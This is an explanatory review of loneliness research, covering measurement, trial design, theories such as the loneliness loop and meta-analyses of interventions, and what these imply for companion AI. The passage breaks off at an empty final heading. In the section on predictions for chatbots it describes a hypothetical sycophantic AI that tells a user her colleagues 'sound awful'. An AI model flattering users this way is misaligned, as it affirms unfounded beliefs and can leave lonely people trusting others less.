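# What loneliness intervention research implies for the design of companion AI

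## Loneliness, its measurement and the design question for companion AI

Loneliness is the distress people feel when they have fewer or poorer relationships than they want. Researchers have looked for ways to relieve it since the 1930s. They have taught conversation skills, set up support groups for the bereaved, and run blood-pressure checks in hotel lobbies so that isolated residents would meet one another. A much-cited finding is that changing how lonely people interpret social life helps more than giving them more contact.

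Many people now also turn to companion AI, meaning conversational systems designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. The older research is relevant to how developers should build these systems because it provides most of the evidence on which kinds of help reduce loneliness. It is harder to say how secure its main result is, and what that result would mean for a machine that itself offers company.

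### Loneliness and isolation

Masi, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness*, define loneliness as the gap between the relationships a person wants and the ones they have. Social isolation is an objective lack of contacts and relationships. Either can occur without the other. Heu (2025), in *A Moment Versus a Lifetime*, quotes a 26-year-old Turkish woman who said, "Sometimes, I feel very lonely even within a relationship." Conversely, a retired man who lives by himself, talks to a neighbour once a week and wants nothing more would be isolated but not lonely.

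The distinction affects what counts as success. A visiting scheme can double the number of people someone sees without making them less lonely because, as Masi and colleagues note, loneliness depends more on the quality of relationships than on their number. Both conditions are common. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) estimates that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide.

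Most loneliness is temporary. *All the Lonely People*, a review of research on loneliness and work, gives the example of someone who feels lonely after starting a new job, which motivates them to get to know their colleagues. Chronic loneliness persists for years, but researchers have no agreed cut-off for it. Heu notes that an early definition required at least two years. One later study counted Spanish adults as chronically lonely if they reported feeling lonely at least sometimes on two occasions three years apart.

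Heu reanalysed 53 interviews with adults in six countries and found that two categories were too few. Twenty people described passing loneliness, and eleven described loneliness that had usually begun in childhood or adolescence and lasted most of their lives. Another sixteen had bouts that returned every few weeks or months, and six had been through a single stretch of several years. The interviewees tended to blame passing loneliness on events such as a break-up. People with lifelong loneliness more often mentioned childhood family relationships, high expectations of other people, or a sense of not fitting in. These are people's own explanations from a small sample, so they don't establish causes. But they suggest that a newcomer to a city and a person who has felt lonely since the age of ten may need different things from a companion AI, even if both give the same answers on a questionnaire.

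### What a loneliness score measures

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 items, such as "How often do you feel alone?" and "How often do you feel close to people?" Respondents answer each on a four-point scale that starts at "never", and totals run from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. Nine of the items, including the second example, describe something good, so researchers reverse their scores before adding them up, as *Hikikomori in the Middle East* explains. Large surveys often use a three-item version. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* gives a correlation of 0.82 between scores on the short and full versions.

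The standard wording sets no time frame. In *Loneliness as a Predictor of Blunted Heart Rate Variability Responses*, Roddick, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 151 Canadian undergraduates answer every item twice, once for the past 24 hours and once for the past five years. The average score was 37.8 for the past 24 hours and 44.0 for the past five years. The two scores correlated at only 0.38, so long-run loneliness accounted for about 14% of the variance in loneliness over the past day (0.38 squared).

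Some studies use an even shorter time frame and ask about the present moment. In *Sustained High‐Loneliness States in Persistent Depressive Disorder*, participants used their phones to rate the statement "At the moment I feel lonely" from 0 to 100. Such a rating, taken a few minutes after a chat with an AI, can show that the chat brought relief, but not that the person's relationships have come closer to what they want. Suppose a user's rating falls from 60 to 50 after every evening conversation and is back at 60 by morning. A study that measured only before and after each chat would correctly find a benefit every time, while one that compared the first morning with the thirtieth would correctly find no change.

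Giving the full UCLA scale straight after a chat doesn't solve the problem. Fifteen minutes of conversation can't change how often someone has felt alone in recent months, so if the score drops, it is probably because a better mood has changed how the person remembers those months. After several weeks, a lower score could reflect a real change, but it would still be ambiguous. A regular user of an AI companion might answer "never" to "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" with the AI in mind, and give the same answer as before about feeling close to people. The total would fall without any change in the user's human relationships. Whether that is a success depends on what one thinks the companion is for.

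### Reading the trials

Most loneliness passes, so people who join a study when they feel lonely will often feel better a month later whatever the researchers do. A before-and-after comparison counts all of that recovery as an effect of the treatment. A randomized trial instead assigns people by chance to the treatment or a comparison group. The two groups then start out alike on average, including in how many people would have recovered anyway, so a difference at the end is evidence about the treatment. Masi and colleagues found that studies without randomization reported larger effects than randomized ones, as expected if some of the apparent benefit was ordinary recovery.

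What the comparison group does also matters. People on a waiting list get nothing, and they know it. If a chatbot beats a waiting list, the cause could be the chatbot, the daily routine, or the pleasure of taking part in something. An active control rules out some of those explanations by giving the comparison group another activity, such as keeping a journal or chatting with an AI about neutral subjects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy debates. Since everyone talked to an AI on the same schedule, a difference between those two groups can be attributed to the subject of the conversation.

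Results usually come with a confidence interval, which shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. Kirk and colleagues also varied how far the AI tried to build a relationship with the user. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, with an interval from 5.35 to 9.45. The difference in helpfulness was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. Because this interval includes zero, the data are consistent with a small benefit, a small harm or no difference. The interval is also narrow enough to make a large difference unlikely, which a small trial with a wide interval couldn't have shown.

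Studies use different questionnaires, and a drop of three points means one thing on a scale from 20 to 80 and another on a scale from 3 to 9. Researchers therefore convert results into a standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. On a loneliness scale, a negative standardized mean difference (SMD) means that the treated group ended up less lonely than the comparison group.

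On a 20-item scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, an SMD of −0.50 is a difference of 5 points, or five items answered one step lower, which a person might well notice. An SMD of −0.10 is a difference of 1 point, or one item answered one step lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person is less lonely than about 69% of the comparison group at an SMD of −0.50 and about 54% at −0.10, where 50% would mean no effect.

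A standard deviation of ten points is realistic. Students' scores in the study by Roddick and colleagues had standard deviations of 10.5 and 11.3, and those for the groups in *Loneliness and diurnal cortisol levels during COVID-19 lockdown* ranged from about 10 to 12. But the conversion depends on who takes part. A trial that admits only very lonely people will tend to have a narrower spread of scores. If the standard deviation were 5, the same 5-point improvement would become an SMD of −1.0 without anyone having benefited more.

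A meta-analysis pools the SMDs from many studies into an average, generally giving more weight to the more precise ones. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for weak comparison groups or badly timed questionnaires. If most of the studies share a flaw, that flaw affects the average too.

### Companion AI and its users

Definitions of companion AI differ mainly in whether they are based on design or use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) bases its definition on design, describing AI companions as chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users". *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five popular companion apps, cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. People also use general systems such as ChatGPT for companionship, according to the same study. A definition based on use includes these systems, and the usage figures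 are a good reason to prefer it.

In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of adults in February 2026 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on an Elon University survey that May, reports a much higher figure of 27% of adult internet users. That figure counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Only 20% of this group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. On a softer question, 38% of the group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". Among Americans aged 13 to 17, McClain, Anderson and colleagues found in autumn 2025 that 12% had used chatbots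 for emotional support or advice.

British figures are higher. A third of the adults in the study by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*, and 20% said they had used an AI companion at least once. Nearly a third of those had tried one only once or twice. The true share is probably lower than 20%, because the sample leaned toward people familiar with the technology. In the sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite.

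The survey results are much closer on which products people use for companionship. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 68% of the British respondents who reported some companionship use had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product built for companionship. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, though not necessarily for company in either case. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) covers 467 British and American adults who use AI socially, of whom 75% named a general-purpose model as their companion and 20% named a dedicated app. So the developers of general assistants are making decisions about companionship whether or not they market it.

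Many of these users aren't lonely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a survey of 404 regular users of companion AI, whose most common reasons for continuing to use it were enjoyment and curiosity. A design that suits lonely users could easily irritate everyone else.

### Three things a companion can do

Suppose a user tells a companion AI that some colleagues went to lunch without her and obviously don't like her. The AI could sympathise, ask about her day and keep talking for as long as she wants. It could suggest that she invite one of the colleagues to lunch tomorrow, and help her write the message. Or it could ask why else they might not have invited her, how she could find out, and whether anything similar has happened before.

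The sympathetic reply gives her company, the suggested invitation sends her to other people, and the questions about the lunch help her think differently about people. In public debate, people tend to recognise only the first two, and ask whether an AI should be a friend or should push its users back toward human friends. If those were the only options, evidence that a machine's company does little for loneliness would automatically count in favour of sending people out to socialise.

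Loneliness researchers have long divided treatments differently. Masi and colleagues sort them into four strategies: improving social skills, enhancing social support, increasing opportunities for contact, and addressing maladaptive social cognition, meaning habits of thought such as expecting rejection. Telling a lonely person to see friends falls under opportunities for contact, while questioning her interpretation of the lunch falls under social cognition. The American Board of Professional Psychology's *The Psychological and Cognitive Effects of Loneliness and Social Isolation* also lists changing unhelpful patterns of thinking and finding opportunities for supported socialising as different approaches. If changing thoughts does work better than adding contact, that is a much stronger reason for the companion to ask its questions about the lunch than to just tell her to go out more.

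The other two strategies, social support and social skills training, are harder to place. A companion that keeps someone company offers a kind of social support, but human professionals ran the groups for the bereaved, and new trials are needed to find out whether support from an AI works the same way. Social skills training falls between the options, since rehearsing a difficult phone call with an AI prepares the user for contact and may also change what she expects from it.

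A companion can combine all three approaches. It might comfort the user, then question her conclusion, then propose the lunch invitation to test it. The approaches can also interfere with each other. If the companion sympathizes by accepting her account of the colleagues, that account is harder to question a minute later, and the invitation may go badly if she sends it while still sure she is disliked.

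## Why loneliness persists: theories and their predictions for chatbots

What a lonely person most needs depends on what is keeping her lonely. She may need company, an introduction to other people, or a second look at her own conclusions. The best-known theory is that loneliness begins as a useful signal and can turn into a loop of suspicion and withdrawal (Cacioppo and Hawkley, 2009, *Perceived Social Isolation and Cognition*). Other researchers put more weight on circumstances. They argue that lonely people often lack good relationships or have lost their place in a group, and may be judging their situation accurately. These accounts have different implications for what a chatbot would do for a lonely user.

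### Loneliness as a signal

Physical pain makes a person pull a hand away from a hot pan before the burn gets worse. Cacioppo and Hawkley think loneliness evolved to work in a similar way, hurting when ties to other people weaken and so pushing people to repair them. Masi and colleagues, including Cacioppo and Hawkley, argue that because human children need food and protection for many years, hunter-gatherer parents who felt no pang when parted from a child would have been less likely to keep that child alive. They also liken loneliness to hunger and thirst, which usually pass because people act on them. That would explain why most loneliness is short.

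The comparison with hunger holds up fairly well in the laboratory. Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, had 30 women spend three eight-hour days alone in a comfortable room. One day included meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family, another only the meals, and another only the calls. Compared with the day that included both, going without calls raised loneliness by 13 points on a 100-point scale and the desire for contact by 14. Fasting raised hunger by 33 points and the desire for food by 35. A day without company therefore produced something like an appetite, but a weaker one than a day without food. It also left the women tired and short of energy, which would make it harder to go out and find people.

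People can also become lonelier without wanting company more. Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, had 40 teenagers spend up to four hours alone on two occasions, once with no contact and once with their phones and the internet. Their loneliness rose both times, though less with the phones, but their craving for social contact did not. People who have been lonely for a long time may crave contact least. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes an experiment in which isolation produced midbrain activity similar to that of people who had fasted. Both this activity and participants' reported craving were weaker in those with high chronic loneliness.

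### How the signal becomes a loop

Early humans who lost their group faced danger as well as grief. Masi and colleagues therefore argue that loneliness makes people more alert to social threats and more eager to reconnect. According to Cacioppo and Hawkley, this alertness gets in the way of reconnecting if the loneliness lasts.

The woman whose colleagues went to lunch without her already feels cut off, so she watches for rejection, mostly without knowing it. She notices the one colleague who didn't smile but not the two who did. She takes the lunch as a judgment of her, though the others may have assumed she was busy, and that evening she remembers other times when people left her out. By morning she expects coldness, so she protects herself by saying little and eating at her desk. Her colleagues conclude that she prefers to be alone and stop inviting her. Their distance is now real, which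 confirms her fear and makes her more watchful the next time.

On this account, lonely people help bring about the treatment they fear. Their beliefs become more accurate as the loop continues, and it may eventually be hard to tell who withdrew first. *Toward a transdiagnostic modifier for clinically significant loneliness in psychiatry* (2026) still explains persistent loneliness in similar terms, and therapists have built treatments that try to break the loop by changing how people interpret social situations.

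### The evidence for each step

The best evidence that loneliness changes how people see their social lives comes from an experiment led by Cacioppo, which Masi and colleagues describe. The researchers used hypnosis to make participants feel more or less lonely. When participants felt lonelier, they also felt shyer, more anxious and angrier, and they rated their social skills, optimism, self-esteem and social support lower. Their relationships had not changed during the session, so the feeling must have changed the ratings. However, someone who relives a lonely time under hypnosis may also relive other problems from that time, which could have affected the ratings too.

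The evidence on attention is more mixed. Cacioppo and Hawkley relied on a test in which people name the colour of a printed word as quickly as they can, and are slower if its meaning distracts them. Negative social words slowed lonely people more than other negative words did, but the source for this was a 2006 conference presentation. Restrepo, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information*, pooled four samples totalling 414 people and found no such effect. Most of these researchers work in the department where Cacioppo and Hawkley developed the theory, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. In three of the samples, they also ran the classic version of the test, in which people are slower to name the ink colour when the word names a different colour. This slowed people by about a tenth of a second, as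 expected, so the method was evidently working.

Other methods give the theory more support. Restrepo and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which lonely adults looked sooner at socially threatening scenes and for longer at scenes of rejection. Finley and Schaefer (2022), in *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness*, report that lonely people are more likely to mislabel facial expressions as negative. Almost all of this research compares lonely people with others at a single point in time. Finley and Schaefer note that loneliness may cause the brain differences between these groups, or the differences may predispose people to loneliness.

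An experiment can separate the two, and *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents* (Towner, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports one with the same 40 teenagers. After each period alone, the teenagers learned that one coloured shape sometimes came with a metallic screech and another never did. They found the shape paired with the screech more unpleasant and anxiety-inducing than they had in an earlier session without isolation. This suggests that a few hours alone can make people quicker to fear things. But the experiment tested fear of a noise rather than of social rejection, and the session without isolation always came first, so some of the difference could be due to the order.

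However, Restrepo and colleagues cite work in which lonely people remembered more social information in general, not only the unpleasant kind. That fits a gentler version of the theory, the reaffiliation model, which *Loneliness and socioemotional memory* presents alongside the loop. In this model, lonely people at first become better at reading faces and other social cues, which helps them reconnect. They come to see others negatively only if the loneliness persists.

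Cognitive distortions are habits of thought such as assuming the worst. *Cognitive Distortions Associated with Loneliness* (Floyd, Ray and Boumis, 2025) examines which ones are common among lonely people. The researchers gave the UCLA Loneliness Scale to 1,000 American adults, then asked 237 people from the loneliest quarter to rate 31 statements written by a mental health counsellor. The answers fell into six patterns. Participants most strongly endorsed essentializing, the belief that one is simply the kind of person who tends to be lonely. Essentializing also had the strongest correlation with loneliness. The next most strongly endorsed were mindreading, which is being sure without evidence that others think badly of you, and then catastrophizing, which is treating loneliness as the worst thing that could happen.

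This is slightly awkward for the loop theory, which is mainly about fear of other people, because the most common belief was about the self. A chatbot that only asked the woman to reconsider her colleagues' motives would not address that belief. The study also has no comparison group of people who aren't lonely, and it can't show whether the beliefs came before the loneliness. Nobody checked whether the beliefs were false, either. A person who agrees that "Nobody wants to be emotionally connected to me, ever" may be exaggerating or may be describing the past ten years fairly.

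Some experiments suggest that loneliness makes people behave more guardedly. In experiments that Cacioppo and Hawkley recount, researchers gave randomly chosen participants a false personality result that predicted a future alone. These participants then behaved more aggressively toward others than the comparison groups did. In *Exposure to loneliness cues reduces prosocial behavior*, people primed to feel lonely acted less helpfully. Studies of everyday preferences point the same way but are correlational. One example is *Loneliness predicts a preference for larger interpersonal distance within intimate space*, which uses ratings of written scenarios.

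The last steps, where other people respond coolly and the lonely person takes this as proof, are the hardest to demonstrate. The main evidence is a study in which 134 American undergraduates recorded their mood at nine random times a day for a week, along with how the conversation was going if they were with someone. According to Masi and colleagues, loneliness was associated with worse moods and worse conversations. Bad moods and bad conversations each predicted more of the other later, and bad conversations affected mood for longer than good ones did. This looks very much like the loop operating within a day.

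However, the students rated their own conversations. A lonely student could have recorded a bad conversation after misreading a friendly chat or after getting a cold reply, so the study can't show that anyone really responded coolly. *Loneliness in Everyday Life*, an earlier report on the project (Hawkley, Burleson and colleagues, 2003), found that the lonely students spent no more time alone than the others. That counts against the idea that they simply lacked contact, at least on a campus, where company is easy to find. They also felt more stress and threat, and differences in social support accounted for this. If they had less support, some of their wariness may have been sensible.

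Studies of whole social networks come closer to measuring other people's behaviour. Cacioppo, Fowler and Christakis, in *Alone in the Crowd*, used data from a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts. Masi and colleagues report that it covered more than 6,000 people between 1983 and 2001, that lonely people drifted toward the edge of the network, and that people around them tended to become lonelier. The theory predicts this drift if others gradually pull away, but it would also happen if illness or a workplace closing made people become lonely and lose friends at the same time.

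The experiments support the early part of the loop better than the later part. Feeling lonely seems to make people view their social lives more negatively, and it may make them less kind. It is much less certain that this is usually enough to drive others away and so keep someone lonely for years.

### When the lonely person is right

Some lonely people see their situation accurately, such as a widow who says that nobody is waiting for her at home. The New Republic's *The Science of Loneliness* describes a rival school of thought in which loneliness is a failure of social networks, and much of the evidence on who is lonely fits it. According to figures cited by Finley and Schaefer, one in three Americans over 45 feel lonely, as do one in two of those with low incomes. In a study of adults aged 50 to 68 that Masi and colleagues describe, lonelier people had more physical symptoms, more stress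 at work and smaller networks, and were less likely to have a spouse to confide in. Although two of them had proposed the loop, Masi and colleagues conclude that a treatment's success may depend on how much it improves a person's actual social environment.

Exclusion may also contribute to loneliness. In the survey by Floyd and colleagues, Black participants averaged 47.6 on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale, compared with 43.4 for other participants. Latino participants averaged 48.9, compared with 43.6 for others. The survey didn't measure discrimination, so it can't show whether discrimination explains these gaps, but it would be odd to assume that errors of interpretation do.

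Loneliness correlates only weakly with objective isolation, at about 0.20 according to Finley and Schaefer. This is the usual objection to the shortage account, but a weak link with the amount of contact is little evidence against the claim that lonely people lack good relationships.

Another account attributes loneliness to the loss of group membership. Someone who retires, emigrates or leaves a church may keep several close friends and still miss being part of the group, and a new confidant will not fully replace that. In UChicago News' *Q&A*, Cacioppo gives the example of being picked last for a school team, which he says hurts if you value the group and is otherwise "no big deal". The direct evidence for this account is more limited than for the loop. Cacioppo and Hawkley mention a brain-imaging experiment in which participants correctly believed that other players had left them out of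 a ball-tossing game, and the exclusion activated a region involved in the distress of physical pain.

These accounts are compatible. A man may become lonely because his wife dies and stay lonely because he comes to assume that their friends only ever liked her. A chatbot has only his account, so it can't easily tell whether he is right. Asking why else the friends might not have called could help him if he has misjudged them, but if they have dropped him, he may feel that the chatbot doesn't believe him.

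### Four predictions for chatbots

If loneliness works like hunger, a chatbot could dull it the way a snack dulls appetite before dinner, leaving the user less inclined to ring a friend. This is the dulled-motive prediction, and the isolation experiments give it some support. In the study by Stijovic and colleagues, women's desire for contact rose by 3.7 points an hour on the isolated day but by only 1.5 on the day with calls. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that isolated mice sought out other mice eagerly at first and then less as time went on, possibly because they had had enough contact. Tomova and colleagues found that teenagers decided faster to work for a reward after total isolation than after isolation with their phones. But the women were talking to friends and family, and the teenagers were mostly messaging friends,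 so neither study shows whether conversation with a chatbot has the same effect.

The same theory allows the opposite result for someone already caught in the loop. Their loneliness no longer prompts useful action, so relieving it might do little harm and might even make them less watchful. The hypnosis study gives some reason for hope, since people's view of their social lives varied with how lonely they felt. The experiment by Towner and colleagues is less encouraging, because access to phones made the teenagers less lonely but did not measurably reduce their heightened response to threat.

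The loop theory also suggests a rehearsal prediction, that a user who practises starting a conversation or raising a grievance with an AI that won't laugh or walk away might then behave less guardedly with people. But the safety of the practice may also limit what the user learns from it. Someone who expects rejection can explain away a chatbot's kind reply because companies design chatbots to be kind, so a real test of that expectation requires a person who could have said no.

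A chatbot could also make the loop worse. Suppose the woman says that her colleagues dislike her, and the AI replies that they sound awful and that she deserves better. This may feel to her like a second opinion, although the AI has heard only her account. The risk is greatest with sycophantic AI, meaning AI that affirms the user's views whether or not they are justified. A chatbot could also confirm her belief without flattering her, if busy or tired colleagues begin to seem cold compared with a companion that is always available. In either case, she might feel better after the conversation but trust people less.

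The shortage account gives less weight to the user's beliefs. It predicts that a user who lacks someone to listen to her will be less lonely for as long as the chatbot listens, an effect we can call replacement. Cacioppo and Hawkley note that lonely people already try to fill the gap by attributing human qualities to pets and gadgets and growing attached to television characters. So they do look for substitutes, though these may not satisfy them. *Helping the heart grow fonder during absence* found that daydreaming about a loved one restored a sense of connection, so some relief is possible without anyone else present. But the experiment had raised participants' loneliness by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the daydreams were about real relationships. Replacement is less promising on the group-membership account, because a chatbot that accepts everyone can't offer the user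 a place in a group she values, though it might help her find one.

A drop in loneliness after a few weeks would fit the dulled-motive, rehearsal and replacement predictions equally well, and it wouldn't rule out confirmation. To tell them apart, researchers also need to measure how much contact users have with people, what users expect from them, and what happens over months or after the chatbot is gone. Researchers have begun to do this by assigning people at random to use or give up AI conversation, and by varying how the AI behaves. The observations that would matter most are these:

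| Prediction | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dulled motive | Users feel less lonely and then seek out people less, and those who get the most relief cut back the most | Users feel less lonely and see people as much as before, or more |
| Rehearsal | Users expect less rejection and start more conversations with people than users who chat for the same time about neutral subjects | Users relax with the chatbot but remain just as anxious and avoidant with people |
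| Confirmation | Users grow surer that others dislike them, especially after talking to an AI that agrees with them | Users' trust in people holds steady or improves, even with an agreeable AI |
| Replacement | Loneliness stays lower while use continues, most of all in people with few good relationships, and returns if the chatbot is withdrawn | Loneliness returns to its old level despite continued use, even in people with few good relationships |

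## What meta-analyses of loneliness interventions found

If people stay lonely mainly because they misread others, treatments that correct the misreading should work better than treatments that provide company. A 2011 meta-analysis by Masi and colleagues tested this and is the best-known evidence for it. They had predicted the result, and two of them had proposed the loop theory behind the prediction. Later reviews, which include many more trials, find larger benefits overall but a much smaller difference in benefit between treatments that change thoughts and those that add contact.

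### The 2011 meta-analysis

Masi and colleagues analysed 50 studies published between 1970 and 2009, grouping them by research design. Twelve studies measured a single group before and after treatment, with an average effect (SMD) of −0.37. Eighteen compared a treated group with a comparison group without random assignment, with an average effect of −0.46. The 20 randomized trials had an average effect of only −0.20, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.08. In 14 of these trials, the individual confidence interval included zero.

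Ordinary recovery and how people ended up in each group could both explain part of the difference between designs. In one Dutch study of home visits, the treated group had agreed to the visits and the comparison group had refused them. People who welcome a visitor may well become less lonely even without the visits. Reviewers still handle this problem differently. The UK government's *Appendix 5 Meta-analyses and Forest plots* presents before-and-after changes as the main result and comparisons with a control group as secondary, although it acknowledges that comparisons with a control group are generally more robust.

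An SMD of −0.20 is a small improvement, which Masi and colleagues calculated to be 1.6 points on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale. Comparison groups in the trials they used for this calculation averaged about 41 points, while healthy older adults in an earlier survey averaged 31.5. The typical improvement was therefore about a sixth of that difference.

The much-cited ranking comes from dividing the 20 randomized trials by strategy. The four trials that addressed maladaptive social cognition had an average effect of −0.60. The twelve that offered social support averaged −0.16, the two that created opportunities for contact averaged −0.06, and the two that taught social skills averaged 0.02. The differences among the four strategies were barely statistically significant (p = 0.05).

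The other two study designs don't confirm the ranking. Among the non-randomized comparisons, strategy made no detectable difference, and the four most effective programmes each used a different strategy. In the before-and-after studies, treatments aimed at social cognition had the largest average effect, −1.58. But that average came from three studies, one with only nine participants, and its confidence interval ran from −3.18 to 0.02.

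### The trials behind the ranking

The −0.60 for changing thoughts comes from four trials with only 352 people in total. One gave Navy recruits cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people identify unhelpful thoughts, test them against evidence and change what they do. Two small trials offered counselling or group sessions to lonely students. The fourth, which had the largest effect (−0.97), offered reminiscence therapy to 92 men in a Taipei nursing home. In eight weekly one-to-one sessions, they shared memories, talked about their feelings and considered how good past relationships might help with present ones.

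Reminiscence therapy's place in this group is debatable. It may change how a man sees his relationships, but it doesn't obviously correct an expectation of rejection, and it also gives him regular personal attention. When the average is recalculated from the published figures without this trial, it shrinks from −0.60 to about −0.40, with an interval from −0.64 to −0.15. That is still more than twice the average for social support, but the difference is no longer statistically significant.

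The evidence against social contact was even weaker. In one of the two trials, researchers taught residents of nursing homes and housing for older people to use email and the internet. In the other, chronically ill women in rural areas joined an online support group. Neither trial arranged for lonely people to meet anyone in person, so the two are poor evidence about what would happen if someone followed a companion AI's suggestion to have lunch with a colleague.

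The social support trials also varied in what they offered. Most involved support groups, professional help or regular phone calls, often for people with a serious illness. But in two the support was a visiting dog, and in another it was a caged budgerigar that stayed in the participant's room for ten days. We can therefore infer little from the average of −0.16 about any particular kind of company.

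### A larger review with a smaller gap

The evidence has grown quickly. *Are loneliness interventions effective in reducing loneliness?* (Lasgaard, Løvschall and colleagues, 2022) included 54 randomized trials. A later review with a nearly identical title, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025), included 280 studies, 122 of them randomized trials. The average effect in those trials was −0.50 (interval −0.60 to −0.39) up to four weeks after treatment, two and a half times the 2011 estimate for randomized trials.

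Treatments may have improved, or researchers may now test different treatments on different people. Bias could also have inflated the newer average. The reviewers rated their confidence in the estimates as low or very low on GRADE, a standard system for judging evidence. A low rating means the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and a very low one means it probably is. We can be fairly confident that loneliness treatments help on average, but not that they help by half a standard deviation.

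*The Best Interventions for Reducing Loneliness*, a newsletter post by Danvers about the 280-study review, gives the review's results for each strategy. The table compares them with those of the randomized trials from 2011. The categories match only roughly. The second row covers programmes such as choirs and community groups.

| Strategy | Trials, Masi and colleagues | Average SMD | Results pooled, as reported by Danvers | Average SMD (95% interval) |
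|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing thoughts, or psychological treatment more broadly | 4 | −0.60 | 48 | −0.59 (−0.77 to −0.41) |
| Opportunities for contact | 2 | −0.06 | 22 | −0.46 (−0.72 to −0.20) |
| Social skills | 2 | 0.02 | 24 | −0.42 (−0.64 to −0.20) |
| Social support | 12 | −0.16 | 36 | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.16) |

Since 2011, the estimated effect of contact has gone from almost zero to −0.46, while the estimate for psychological treatment has barely changed. The 2011 estimate for contact was unreliable because it was based on only two trials.

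Psychological treatment still has the largest estimated effect, but most of its interval lies within the interval for contact. Its estimated advantage over contact is 0.13. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the data are compatible with anything from an advantage of 0.45 to a disadvantage of 0.19, so contact could be more effective. The comparison with social skills training is similarly uncertain.

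Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between their estimates is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals for psychological treatment and social support also overlap slightly, between −0.47 and −0.41, but the same rough calculation gives a difference of 0.27, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.51. For the true difference to be zero, one estimate would have to be too high and the other too low, which is less likely than either error alone. According to Danvers, the review found that social support had a significantly smaller effect than the other strategies (p = 0.016).

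For companion AI, the low ranking of social support may matter more than which intervention ranks first. In this review, social support means regular care and companionship, such as befriending schemes. *Tackling social disconnection* (Hansen, Nes and colleagues, 2024) describes such support as mostly one-directional, whereas programmes that build social networks emphasize mutual benefit. A chatbot that listens every evening and needs nothing in return is more like a befriending scheme than a social network such as a choir. The comparison is imperfect because a volunteer visitor is a person who has chosen to come. But if human befriending has the smallest average effect, there is little reason to assume that artificial company will have a large one.

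Danvers instead concludes that the best way to deal with loneliness isn't just to "get out there" and join groups, but the figures only weakly support this. Programmes that got people into groups did nearly as well as psychological treatment, and the remaining difference may not be real. However, a programme that organizes a choir and welcomes newcomers does much more than advise someone to find one, so an AI that only gives the advice can't count on the same benefit.

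### Do other reviews agree?

Psychological treatment does well in most reviews, but estimates of the size and certainty of its benefits vary. In *What works to reduce loneliness*, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) identify psychological therapy and structured social activities as the most effective approaches. Hansen and colleagues examined 29 reviews of randomized trials. They found psychological treatments most promising for loneliness and social programmes most promising for isolation, which makes sense if loneliness and isolation are different problems.

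Hansen and colleagues applied strict criteria and rated the quality of 15 of those 29 reviews as critically low, ten as low and four as moderate. In 26 cases, the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance, which makes it easier to adjust the analysis after seeing the results. Hansen and colleagues also found six earlier overviews of this kind. Two reported that at least some treatments worked, but the other four found no effect or weak and inconsistent effects.

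*Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* (Zeas-Sigüenza, Voldstad and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 trials in adults, all published since 2013. Treated groups were 0.65 standard deviations less lonely than comparison groups, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.26. CBT had the largest effect, at 0.73. *The effectiveness of interventions to prevent loneliness and social isolation*, an overview of studies in older people living at home, found an average effect of 0.63, with an interval from −0.10 to 1.36. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the two estimates are nearly identical and both are very imprecise.

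Reviewers also disagree about how long the benefits last. Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues found no significant effect at follow-up, but only five of their 16 trials followed participants after treatment ended, so they could easily have missed a lasting benefit. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* included 72 studies with later measurements, and found effects one to six months after treatment similar to those in the first four weeks. That is better evidence that benefits can last for some months, but it doesn't show what happens after a year or more, and someone could realistically use a companion AI for that long.

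### Digital and in-person help

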